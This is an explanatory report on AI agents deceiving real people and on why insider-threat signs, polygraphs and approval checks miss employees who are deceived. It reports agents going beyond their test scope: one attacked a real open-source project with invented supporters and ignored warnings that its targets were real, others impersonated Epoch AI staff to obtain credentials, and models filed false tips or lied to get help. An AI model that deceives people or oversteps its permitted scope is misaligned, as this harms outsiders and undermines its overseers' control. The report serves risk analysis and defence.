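AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous hacking. It does this to measure the most a model can do, and the public does not get models in this form. AISI had also left internet access on to let the agents download tools, so they did not have to break out of a sealed environment to reach real people.

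AISI had switched off the filters, which might otherwise have stopped the attack early. But AISI says nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and that its deception, which included inventing supporters for its code, was a by-product of pursuing the task.

Nobody specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering either. AISI says it had not specifically told them to stay off the open internet, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the prompt forbade what its model did. The prompt may have forbidden some uses of the internet but not others.

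In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, which seems right. But the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

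### Whether the agent knew the people were real

In August AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), refers cautiously to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". The agent could have mistaken them for part of a test, because AISI had placed it in a simulated network and asked it to attack things there.

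On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how alignment failures contributed to the incident, and Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The findings make it less likely that Mythos 5 was simply confused. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and went ahead. Its internal reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated.

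Anthropic similarly found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers did not reliably stop it.

Andrew Yoon, a researcher at CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's capabilities and dangers, had already concluded in August that the model acted "with apparent awareness that it was targeting a real person". Still, the model may not have believed what it was told. It would have had some reason for doubt, because testers sometimes make false statements about the environment. In separate incidents, Anthropic says, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. But a model that acknowledges possible harm to a person and then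 proceeds is at best taking a large risk with someone else's project.

The answer matters a great deal for judging the model and very little for the maintainer, who faced the same false accounts either way.

Anthropic also replayed the incident by restarting models from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. The 83% applies only to runs that had already reached that point. The original 43 runs suggest that Mythos 5 would attack a real project in a much smaller share of all hacking tests.

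Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they did recognise the tests, their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would treat a maintainer in ordinary use.

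An independent review could help settle some of this. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry one out, and that the two were still working out its scope. METR has also signed a separate agreement with Anthropic, which covers incidents in other evaluations. Anthropic said its post announcing that agreement does not cover the AISI incident. The main evidence about the model's motives therefore comes from the body that ran the test and the company that built the model. Both have published findings that embarrass them, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible.

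### 487 messages to Epoch AI

In October 2026 a group of agents tried to get information from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was running the agents to see whether they would misbehave when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems, but the problems did not exist. In its instructions, the company repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

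On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website for administrators' login details and records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened a "hotline" where agents could write to them. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that 487 messages arrived within three hours. Some of the agents posed as real Epoch employees, and others as engineers or auditors who wanted benchmark data.

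These pretexts are ordinary, since people at a research organisation ask colleagues for evaluation records, and an auditor might have good reason to want them. An agent with better information about Epoch might have written a request that looked much like normal work.

But the staff were unlikely to be fooled. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, they set up the hotline after spotting suspicious activity, so they already expected its messages to come from software, and they used them to understand what the agents were trying to do. The rate would also have suggested that software was sending them, since 487 messages in three hours is about one every 22 seconds. The episode therefore shows which false identities the agents chose, but it is a poor test of whether an unsuspecting employee would have believed them.

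There is no sign that any employee complied. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that agents impersonated staff and states that "No private data was accessed." The answers the agents wanted did not exist, so nobody could have supplied them. An employee could still have given them a password or access to real evaluation records, but Epoch's statement seems to rule out at least the loss of private data.

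Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue testing on a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents reached the real site anyway. From 26 October Epoch took part in further experiments knowing the agents would have internet access, and the impersonations continued. According to TecnoAndroid, agents in the experiments also posed as employees to persuade an AI assistant to reveal protected data. Trajectory Labs suspended all tests on 2 November.

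Trajectory Labs says the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, with its built-in safeguards active. Epoch did not independently verify which model they used. If Trajectory Labs is right, the agents impersonated people even with the developer's filters on, so one objection to the AISI incident, that the filters had been switched off, does not apply here.

The company says it never asked the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. It also admits mistakes, including failing to get Epoch's permission beforehand. Its instructions pushed the agents hard. An agent that must never give up on an unsolvable task will run out of honest methods, and the experiment was designed to find out what it does then. The result does not show how often agents impersonate people when they are allowed to report failure.

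Even so, an employer could create similar conditions by accident. A manager might tell an agent to keep working until a job is finished without realising that somebody has withdrawn the access it needs. AISI itself made some of its tasks seem impossible by mistake.

### A false tip to the police

An agent can also make a false statement to real people without facing any obvious obstacle. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

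The Associated Press reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. If it had, a detective doing the job properly might have spent time following it up. The model was apparently completing a form because a web page contained one, not trying to get a detective to act, which is a different kind of carelessness from inventing supporters for malicious code.

### Influence without a proven pretext

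People sometimes take harmful actions because of an AI agent even when no one has shown that the agent tried to deceive them. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta acted on an AI agent's flawed technical advice. The change reportedly exposed company and user data to staff who were not authorized to see it.

The engineer looks very much like an unwitting insider, and the agent belonged to the engineer's own organisation. However, the agent's advice seems simply to have been bad, and a human colleague could have given it. The agent did not give a false reason in pursuit of some other aim.

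The distinction may not matter much to anyone trying to limit the damage on the day, but it affects what we can conclude from the incident. The Meta case supports the claim that employees will take consequential steps based on what an agent tells them, which the experiments on AI supervisors left open, but not the claim that agents are setting out to exploit this.

In mid-2026, projects related to Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, reportedly accepted changes from an AI agent. This case is harder to classify. Maintainers often accept useful contributions from people they have never met, so acceptance alone does not establish deception. The case would involve a pretext only if the agent lied about who it was or what a change was for, and the maintainers relied on the lie. If they knew they were dealing with an AI agent and judged the code on its merits, they were not deceived,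 even if accepting it was a mistake.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had collected 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents took steps clearly against their user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The number of people deceived into taking a sensitive action could be far smaller, or zero, because METR scores deception by the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. An agent that deletes a file and then hides the deletion from its user would count as deceptive, although it has not persuaded the user to do anything.

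### Two earlier examples

The best-known story about an AI system deceiving someone dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, outside testers examined whether it could get help from people. The model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

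This is a real pretext, and it worked, but the worker had no employer's systems to protect, and solving one CAPTCHA does little damage. The story is now mainly evidence that false excuses of this kind are not new.

Anthropic's 2025 simulations, which include the blackmail test in the previous section, come closest to an agent working against its own employer, but the employer and its staff were fictional.

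### Requests and outcomes

| Case | Person or body the agent approached | What was false | Did they comply? | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test, July 2026: code change | Maintainer of an open-source project | The supporters' identities and the apparent purpose of the code | No | AISI set the hacking challenge; the agent chose to attack a real project |
| AISI test, July 2026: direct messages | Developers and other members of the public | The reasons for running the code | AISI found no resulting harm; one person opened suspect code in isolation | AISI, as above |
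| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Epoch's staff | The senders' identities | No sign of it; Epoch says no private data was accessed | Trajectory Labs, which set an impossible task |
| Philadelphia police site, July 2026 | Police, through a web form | The claim of possible information about a murder | No; the tip never reached them | The model invented the task under a general instruction |
| Meta, March 2026 | An engineer | The advice was wrong, but no pretext is proven | Yes | Meta staff were using the agent for ordinary work |
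| Fedora-related projects, mid-2026 | Project maintainers | No pretext is proven | Reportedly yes | Not established |
| GPT-4 and TaskRabbit, 2023 | A freelance worker | The reason for needing help | Yes | The testers |
| Anthropic simulations, 2025 | Fictional employees | Often nothing, as with a blackmail threat | No real person took part | Anthropic designed the scenarios |

None of these cases shows a deceived employee completing a sensitive action for a misaligned agent. The TaskRabbit worker believed a false excuse but had no sensitive access. The Meta engineer had sensitive access and used it, but there is no evidence that the agent was trying to mislead anyone. An agent used deliberate deception to request a sensitive action from the GitHub maintainer, who refused.

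In the AISI and Epoch cases, the testers had also chosen the agents' final goal, but nobody had approved the plan to reach it by deceiving outsiders. AISI treats its incident as partly a failure of alignment, since an agent that works as intended should respect limits on how it completes a task. Some readers will hesitate to call such deception misalignment, particularly where the instructions left no honest way to succeed. The maintainer would have suffered the same harm either way.

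The lack of a completed case is less reassuring than it seems, because neither of the large 2026 tests could have produced the kind of deception in the administrator's example. In both tests, the agents approached strangers from outside the targets' organisations. They had to invent identities, and the people they approached had good reason to be wary. Neither test gave an agent a trusted place inside a company, staff who were used to its requests, and a reason to mislead them.

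## Why signs of guilt and secrecy miss the deceived employee

If an AI agent used a trusted place in a company to mislead someone like the administrator in the first section's example, an insider-threat programme might not pick that person out. Many employers run these programmes to watch staff for warning signs such as money trouble, rule-breaking or unexplained contacts. Researchers found most of these signs by studying people who knew they were betraying someone.

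### What the studies of spies cover

The US Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the capture of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or related offences. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 of them, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209.

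The database includes only people who were convicted or for whom there is clear evidence that they spied, tried to spy or meant to. That rule makes sense for a study of spies, but it leaves out nearly everyone who helped a foreign intelligence service without knowing it.

Most of the 209 had a recognisable motive. Among the 67 who began after 1989, PERSEREC's coders judged that money was the only or main motive for 25 and loyalty to another country or cause for 24. Another 10 acted mainly out of resentment, usually about work, and 7 to please someone. The coders worked largely from press reports, books and court papers, and Herbig calls their judgements subjective.

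She also counts the troubles and changes that people reported in the spies' lives. Of the 209, 33% had trouble with debt, 21% showed unexplained affluence while spying, 17% seemed greedy and 10% had marital problems. Only 6% were said to have started behaving very differently once the spying began. Information is missing for many of the spies, so the true shares are probably higher. The larger problem is the lack of matching figures for Americans who did not spy, since plenty of loyal people are in debt.

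Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, arrange such signs into a sequence with four elements:

1. predispositions, such as a psychiatric condition, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group
2. stressors, such as a bereavement, a bad appraisal or debt
3. concerning behaviour at work, such as security violations, arguments or unreported travel
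4. a poor response from the organisation, which ignores the behaviour or handles it so roughly that it makes matters worse.

Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage, illustrates the stressors. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. He said he did most of his spying in the three years before she died. As an example of the fourth element, Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring executives' messages. He hacked the company several years later and blamed the humiliating way its security staff had treated him.

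The quoted percentages come from several studies. In one, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92% of insiders had been through at least one bad event at work before they gave a foreign government protected information. To judge the second figure, it would help to know how many ordinary employees have had a bad event at work. If 60% had, such events would be only about one and a half times as common among these insiders.

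Shaw and Sellers do not claim they can predict who will turn on an employer. They say that few people with the predispositions ever do, and that the science of determining security risks is still at an early stage. They recommend the model mainly for assessing people who have already come to a security team's attention.

Shaw and Sellers are much more definite about who does not belong on the path, writing that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." That may well be true of deliberate acts, but the administrator who extended an account is a normal, well-adjusted person. Shaw and Sellers use a Defense Department definition of "insider" that includes people who do harm "unwittingly", yet their four elements have no obvious place for such a person. They come closest when they remark that someone preparing a hostile act may seek the cooperation of "witting or unwitting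 others". In that case the planner is on the path, and the deceived employee is a resource in the plan. An AI agent acting as the planner has no marriage, debts or drinking habit for a colleague to notice.

### Motive, concealment and action

The signs can be grouped by what produces them. Some reflect a motive, or a strain that might add to one. Others reflect concealment, and the rest are things the person does to carry out the betrayal. The examples below come from Shaw and Sellers, Herbig's data and a US Army list that Herbig quotes. The last row is the exception and describes the unwitting insiders of earlier sections.

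| Sign | What it reflects | Would the administrator show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, a grudge, loyalty to another country | Motive | About as often as colleagues do |
| Drinking, bereavement, a bad appraisal | Strain | About as often as colleagues do |
| Unreported contact with foreign officials | Concealment | No more often than colleagues do |
| Affluence with no visible source of income | Concealment of payment | No more often than colleagues do |
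| Trying to get information the job does not require | Action outside the person's authority | No more often than colleagues do |
| Extending an account or paying an invoice for a false reason | Action within the person's authority | Yes |

Unexplained affluence belongs under concealment because spending only looks odd when the spender can't say where the money came from. It could also count as a sign of motive, since it suggests that the person wanted money. The sign also misses many deliberate spies, since 34 of the 50 recent offenders whose payment is known received nothing.

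Rule-breaking is a useful sign of betrayal because a spy often has to exceed their authority to get what the buyer wants. But the agent chose an administrator who already had the authority to do what it asked, so the action broke no rule that the administrator knew about.

Herbig lists five things an act of espionage requires: an opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, a lack of internal restraint and weak external restraint. The administrator had an opportunity, and the firm's checks were weak. But the administrator never had the idea of harming the firm and had no motive to. The administrator's internal restraint was probably normal too, since people can't hold back from a betrayal they don't know they are committing. The opportunity came from the job and the weak checks from the employer, so we can infer almost nothing from them about the employee's character.

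Only the last row of the table distinguishes the administrator from colleagues, and only slightly, because colleagues extend accounts too. Somebody has to find out that the reason given for the extension was false. Activity logs and reports from employees can help with that, but assessing the administrator's character cannot.

### Working the odds

Likelihood ratios show how much a sign is worth. Suppose a firm has 10,000 staff, of whom 10 are recruited insiders (including any who volunteered), or 1 per 1,000. Half of the recruited insiders show a certain sign, such as evasive answers about their contacts, and so do 5% of everyone else. The sign is therefore 10 times as common among recruited insiders:

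recruited insiders flagged = 10 × 0.50 = 5

others flagged = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

chance that a flagged person is a recruited insider = 5 ÷ 505 ≈ 1%

The sign raises the chance that someone is a recruited insider tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But about 99 of every 100 people it flags are still not recruited insiders, which is a good reason to treat a flag as a prompt for further enquiry and not as an accusation.

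Now suppose that 10 of the other 9,990 employees are unwitting insiders. They have nothing to hide, so they show the sign as often as anyone else, and their likelihood ratio is 1:

unwitting insiders flagged = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

chance that a flagged person is an unwitting insider = 0.5 ÷ 505 ≈ 0.1%

Employees are equally likely to be unwitting insiders whether or not they show signs of guilt or secrecy. By contrast, an employee who shows no signs is only about half as likely as the average employee to be a recruited insider.

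Collecting more signs does not help identify an unwitting insider either, because each extra sign multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged. For a recruited insider, two independent signs, each with a ratio of 10, raise the chance to about 9%, and three raise it to about 50%. Real signs are rarely independent, since debt, divorce and drinking often come together, so the true gain would be smaller. Shaw and Sellers suggest a similar method, in which analysts assign points to each risk factor and compare a person's total with known cases.

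The assumed sign is also better than most real ones. None of the signs in Herbig's data reached 50%. Trouble with debt came closest at 33%, and if 20% of all employees had similar trouble, it would be less than twice as common in Herbig's cases as among employees generally. A sign also helps only if someone reports it. In a 1994 poll that Herbig cites, half of respondents said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and half said they would first advise the colleague to stop. Staff with security clearances are required to report such things, but very few did.

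The ratio for unwitting insiders may not be exactly 1. A bereaved or overworked employee may read tickets less carefully, which would make stressors slightly more common among deceived people. But employers often vet the staff they trust with sensitive actions, so the people most worth deceiving may have fewer debts and grievances than average. PERSEREC's data cannot measure either effect, because most deceived people are not in it. Even if 6% of unwitting insiders showed the sign instead of 5%, a flag would raise the chance that an employee is an unwitting insider only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

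Indicators become more useful after someone has discovered the harm, because their absence can help to clear a deceived employee. Suppose investigators know that an employee made a damaging change and think it equally likely that the employee was recruited or deceived. They look for a sign that would be absent in 50% of recruited insiders and 95% of deceived ones. If they do not find it, the chance that the employee was deceived rises from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%.

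### What a polygraph would find

A polygraph records physical responses, such as heart rate, while a person answers questions. An examiner infers from these whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined polygraph screening of government employees and worked through an example with 10,000 staff, 10 of them spies.

If examiners set the test to catch most of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and 8 of them are spies. The other 1,598 are loyal employees, about 16% of the non-spies. Examiners can avoid most of these false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for failing someone, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass.

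| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Others who fail, out of 9,990 | 1,598 (16%) | 39 (0.4%) |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected failures among 10 unwitting insiders | 1.6 | 0.04 |

The last row is an inference and not part of the council's example. A screening question might be whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An employee who gave a file to an impostor, believing that a cleared colleague had asked for it, would honestly answer no, although the answer is false. The council recognises that people can be wrong about whether their answers to such questions are true. If the polygraph responds to the strain of lying, this employee should fail about as often as any other honest person, 16% of the time at the looser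 threshold.

That inference needs testing on people who have been deceived. The council calculated the 16% failure rate rather than measuring it, and assumed a test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. It described the evidence on polygraphs overall as "scanty and scientifically weak". Most of the studies it relied on used mock crimes, in which the guilty participants knew what they had done.

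A more accurate polygraph would not help find unwitting insiders. Supporters of the most common technique say it is now at least 90% accurate, according to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update of the council's report. If they are right, that accuracy would help catch spies and clear loyal staff, but it would also clear more unwitting insiders. Even a perfect lie detector would pass all of them, because they believe they are telling the truth.

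The National Research Council says that anxiety can produce the same responses as lying, and that truthful people whom others believe guilty may react as a liar would. An administrator questioned after a data leak might therefore fail the test more than 16% of the time. But an innocent colleague facing the same suspicion might too, and the test would still not show which of them had extended the account.

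The council thought that polygraph programmes might be useful in other ways, by deterring people from spying and getting them to admit things. Neither benefit applies to someone who doesn't know there is anything to admit. The council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph can lead organisations to relax their other precautions. That would be especially harmful here, because those precautions are the ones that might catch a false request.

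### When the pretext demands secrecy

All of this assumes that the employee has nothing to hide, which could be wrong in at least four ways. Most obviously, the requester may ask for secrecy, as the fake executives in the SEC's fraud cases did. An employee who complies may show signs of concealment without feeling guilty.

So the likelihood ratio for these employees is probably above 1. We can only guess how far above, because the SEC's cases do not record how the employees seemed to the people around them. If 20% of them became noticeably guarded, compared with 5% of other staff, the ratio would be 4, and a flag would raise the chance from 0.1% to about 0.4%. That is a real improvement, but probably not enough to prompt an urgent investigation.

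Some of the usual signs would still be absent. The employee has no secret income and no private loyalty to explain away.

More importantly, the requester decides whether to ask for secrecy. A fraudster with a strange request needs secrecy because a colleague who heard about the request might object. An agent that wants a routine extension to a service account gains nothing from secrecy, and asking for it would make an ordinary ticket look odd. This objection is therefore strong for large, unusual payments but very weak for the administrator's case.

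### When the employee has doubts

An employee can believe a request and still notice something odd about it, as the Arup employee and some of Hofling's nurses did. These cases don't show how common such doubts are among deceived employees.

Employees who settle their doubts about a request on their own may show little that a colleague could notice. Those who don't settle them are likely to ask somebody rather than hide them. A manager who hears an administrator ask whether anyone knows about a data migration learns more from that question than from a list of indicators.

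Unease might matter more in a polygraph test. An administrator who is worried about one ticket could react to a question about unauthorised access, and might fail more often than an employee with no worries. It is hard to guess how much more often, because loyal employees also worry about old mistakes when a polygraph examiner asks them about security.

An unwitting insider may have some doubts about a request but still believes it is legitimate work. Someone who thinks a request is probably improper and grants it anyway, to avoid an argument, is no longer unwitting. That person has something to hide, so the usual indicators apply to them as to anyone else who knowingly breaks a rule.

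### When the employee finds out and says nothing

Surveys offer some direct evidence that employees hide security mistakes. In a survey of 200 employees in Australia and New Zealand, one in four said they were too embarrassed to report such mistakes (Cyber Daily, *Quarter of Aussie workers ‘too embarrassed’ to report security incidents*, 2026). ITPro's *The worst thing an employee could do* cites a 2024 survey in which a quarter of workers were too scared to report security problems.

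Their fear is understandable. The same article cites research by the security company Egress that found just over half of employees who fell for phishing faced discipline. ITPro's *77% of security leaders say they'd fire staff who fall for phishing* covers another survey, in which 77% of IT leaders said they would dismiss staff who fell for scams. One in five respondents had themselves failed to report falling for a malicious link or phishing email.

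All of these surveys come from security companies that sell products or training meant to deal with the problem. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, written by researchers who study simulated phishing, offers some academic support, saying that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting incidents. The survey questions were also about mistakes in general. An employee who has sent a fraudster a million dollars may be much more frightened than one who clicked a link, or may realise that the payment can't be hidden.

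Still, it seems likely that a fair number of deceived employees who learn the truth would keep quiet. They then have a secret like any other, and may give evasive answers or alter a log. A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that 30% of unwitting insiders eventually find out, that a quarter of those hide it, and that half of the people hiding it show the sign. Everyone else shows it 5% of the time:

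share with something to hide = 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%

share showing the sign = (0.075 × 0.50) + (0.925 × 0.05) ≈ 8.4%

likelihood ratio = 8.4% ÷ 5% ≈ 1.7

If every unwitting insider learned of the deception, the ratio would rise to about 3.3. This result is only illustrative, because only the one-in-four figure has evidence behind it, and that figure comes from a survey on a different question. Still, the result suggests that shame could make the indicators mildly informative.

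However, a deceived employee starts hiding something only after taking the action and learning that it was harmful. They may never learn this if no money goes missing.

An employer that punishes deceived staff will also cause more of this concealment. It might then catch a few by their evasive behaviour, but it would have learned of the problem sooner if they had felt able to report it.

### When an unwitting helper becomes a knowing one

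Repeated requests could also change what the employee knows. Intelligence officers have long used small favours to prepare people for larger ones, as in the KGB manual's account of Baumgarten.

Herbig describes a similar opening in the case of Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in Louisiana. A contact who worked for the Chinese government encouraged Kuo to ask friends in government jobs about American attitudes towards China, a question a friend could answer without feeling disloyal. Prosecutors later charged Kuo and a defence official, Gregg Bergersen, and Herbig lists both men as recruits. The case shows only that such requests can start out looking innocent, and does not prove that Bergersen was ever unwitting.

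The PERSEREC data can't show how often people who begin innocently go on to spy on purpose. The database would include those who did, but not those who stopped at the first strange request or never saw anything strange. Herbig does find that about 40% of the recruits since 1990 came in through family or friends, where a gradual start seems plausible.

The same thing might happen at work through a series of tickets. An agent asks the administrator for one extension, then wider access, then an exception to a rule. The administrator may eventually realise that the migration does not explain all these requests. If they report it, the deception ends. If they carry on to avoid admitting to the earlier tickets, they now have a secret, much like a false-flag recruit.

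Once employees suspect that the requests are false, the usual signs of guilt and secrecy can appear. But most of these employees will probably not become accomplices, since they have no money, ideology or relationship to keep them going, only embarrassment. An agent that makes only routine requests may never give the administrator a reason to become suspicious. The objection is therefore a reason to expect employees to remain unwitting for less time, particularly when the requests grow, but it does not make the first few tickets any easier to detect.

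### The claim that survives

Signs of guilt and secrecy are of little or no use in identifying an employee who believes a request is ordinary work, as long as nobody has asked for secrecy and the employee has not discovered the truth. The research behind these indicators studied people who knew what they were doing, so this conclusion is an inference from what the indicators measure. It applies to the administrator from the day of the ticket for as long as the migration seems real, but not to a clerk whom a fake executive has told to keep the request secret, or to an administrator who learns the truth a month later and alters the log.

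The period it does cover is the one in which an employer could still refuse the request or reverse the action cheaply.

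## Checks on the request and the action

An employee who has nothing to hide still leaves evidence that an employer can examine. In the administrator's case, the evidence includes a ticket, a log entry and a service account that keeps its access longer than it should. The employer can compare each with something the requester does not control.

| What to examine | What to compare it with | What the firm would find in the administrator's case |
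|---|---|---|
| The message | The requester's usual wording, deadlines and channel | An ordinary ticket |
| Its origin | The real sender, and whoever instructed the sender | The firm's own agent, perhaps with no human instruction behind the request |
| The stated purpose | A project record that somebody else keeps | No migration that needs the account |
| The resulting action | What the account does with its access | Database use that no approved project explains |
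| Similar requests | Tickets the same agent sent to other employees | Possibly more tickets about the same migration |

Firms can detect many outside fraudsters by a clumsy message or a false sender. A request from the firm's own agent would show neither sign, so the firm has to check the purpose of the request, what happens afterwards and what else the agent has asked for.

### Watching requests as well as employees

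Software that flags unusual user behaviour typically compares an employee's activity with their usual pattern and raises an alert when it differs, for example when someone who works days downloads thousands of files at night. A recruited insider may have to do something like that, but the administrator does not. If the administrator normally extends between 5 and 15 accounts a week, the false ticket might raise one week's total from ten to eleven, and an alert sensitive enough to detect that would go off in most weeks.

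The software might flag the service account instead, if the account starts reading records it has never read before. But by then the agent already has access, and it may use the account much as the firm's other software always has.

Comparing requests across employees can reveal a pattern that no single employee's record shows. In the earlier example of a divided task, sorting tickets by requester and stated purpose would group the three tickets, which were all for a migration that is missing from the project list.

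This only works if the records show which agent asked and why, and many do not. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their own logins with agents. The log then attributes the agent's actions to the person. Justin Beals, founder of the compliance company Strike Graph, tells SC Media that firms should give every agent its own identity and monitor its behaviour in real time.

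Genuine projects also produce bursts of tickets, so a cluster is weak evidence of false requests until someone checks whether the project exists. An agent could also give each team a different reason. Sorting by purpose would then fail to group the requests, but sorting by agent or by the data involved would still work. A single false request has no others to compare it with. Support for this kind of monitoring comes from reasoning and practitioners' advice, so it is hard to say how many false requests it would catch.

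### Four payments at Peebles Media

A fraud against Peebles Media Group, a magazine publisher in Glasgow, shows how several checks can fail in succession. The fraud is unusually well documented because the firm sued the employee. The judge, Lord Summers, reproduced the emails and went through each payment in his judgment, *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly* (2019).

Patricia Reilly was the firm's credit controller, whose main job was to chase customers who owed it money. On Friday 9 October 2015 she received emails that seemed to come from the managing director, Yvonne Bremner, who was on her way to Tenerife. They asked for an urgent payment of £24,800 to a consultancy. Neither Reilly nor her line manager had heard of it, but the line manager, who could make online payments and was about to go on holiday herself, put the money through in about two minutes.

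On Monday the fraudster asked for another payment, of £75,200. Reilly was now alone in the office, so she used her line manager's bank login, and the line manager confirmed the PIN by text message. On Tuesday Reilly made two more payments, of £56,750 and £36,500, bringing the total to £193,250. The part-time finance director came in on Thursday and contacted the bank, which recovered about £85,000.

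Reilly had kept the emails and printed the transaction numbers for the firm's files. A recruited insider would have had good reason to destroy them. A deceived employee can generally show investigators the request, tell them the reason given for it and name colleagues who may have received a similar one. The employee is likely to do this willingly if asked early.

That willingness may not last. By the time of the trial, the firm had dismissed Reilly and sued her. She first claimed that her line manager had taught her to make online payments, then withdrew the claim, and the judge did not believe what she said about a transfer between two company accounts. She had nothing to hide when she made the payments, but anyone who is sued has a reason to change their story in their own favour, and the emails were better evidence than her memory of them.

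### Calling back on another channel

Out-of-band verification means checking a request through a separate channel that the requester does not control. For example, a clerk who receives a payment instruction by email calls the supposed sender on a number the firm already had. A fraudster who controls the email conversation probably doesn't control that phone.

Reilly came close to doing this. On the first day she rang the real Bremner and left a voicemail saying the internet was slow and she needed a company's address for a payment. Bremner listened to it in Tenerife that evening, apparently saw nothing odd in it, and did not ring back. Lord Summers found that the fraud would have come to light if Reilly had mentioned the emailed instruction. He did not blame her for leaving it out, because she thought Bremner had sent it.

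The call went to the right person over a safe channel and still failed, because Reilly was asking for an address and wasn't trying to verify anything. The employee has to repeat the instruction during a call-back and wait for an answer before acting.

The bank made a similar mistake. Its fraud team thought Tuesday's payments looked suspicious and phoned the firm. Both authorised people were on holiday, so the bank spoke to Reilly. She truthfully confirmed that she had made the payments, which showed that no stranger had broken into the account but not that Bremner wanted anyone paid. The bank's relationship manager then released the money.

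The type of action also has to determine whether employees verify a request, because a good pretext won't make them suspicious. Beals makes this point about software. Although the maintainer refused the AISI test agent's malicious code, Beals wants every contribution formally verified, whoever sends it, because the next reviewer may be less alert.

If the request comes from the firm's own agent, calling the team that runs the agent would only confirm the ticket, so the administrator needs to ask whoever is responsible for migrations or check a schedule that person keeps. Checking the schedule fails if the agent can edit it, because the agent could add a migration before asking for the extension.

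Most of the evidence for call-backs seems to come from frauds like this one, where it is fairly clear what a proper call would have revealed. These cases are much weaker evidence of how often busy employees would make the call.

### A second approver

The appeal of dual authorisation, in which two people must approve an action, is partly arithmetical. Suppose a false request deceives each approver 5% of the time, and that one approver's mistake makes the other's no more likely:

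chance of deceiving both = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

But both approvers usually read the same request. Suppose the story that deceived the first approver also deceives the second in 60% of those cases:

chance of deceiving both = 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

Out of 1,000 false requests, 30 now succeed instead of two or three. A single approver would let 50 through, so the second signature prevents 40% of the successes rather than the 95% expected from the first calculation.

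The 60% is only an illustration, but the real figure might be high, because the two approvers have often had the same training and the second may treat the first one's signature as evidence that somebody has checked the request. At Peebles, the line manager took the payee and the amount from Reilly. Neither knew what the payment was for, and each may have taken the other's lack of concern as a sign that it was in order.

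The first approver may also take less care, knowing that a colleague will look next.

| Assumptions | Chance that a false request succeeds |
|---|---|
| One approver, deceived 5% of the time | 5% |
| Two approvers, independent | 0.25% |
| Two approvers, and the same story deceives the second 60% of the time | 3% |
| As above, but the first approver relaxes and accepts 10% of false requests | 6% |
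| First approver at 5%, and the second checks a separate record and falls for 10% of the stories that deceived the first | 0.5% |

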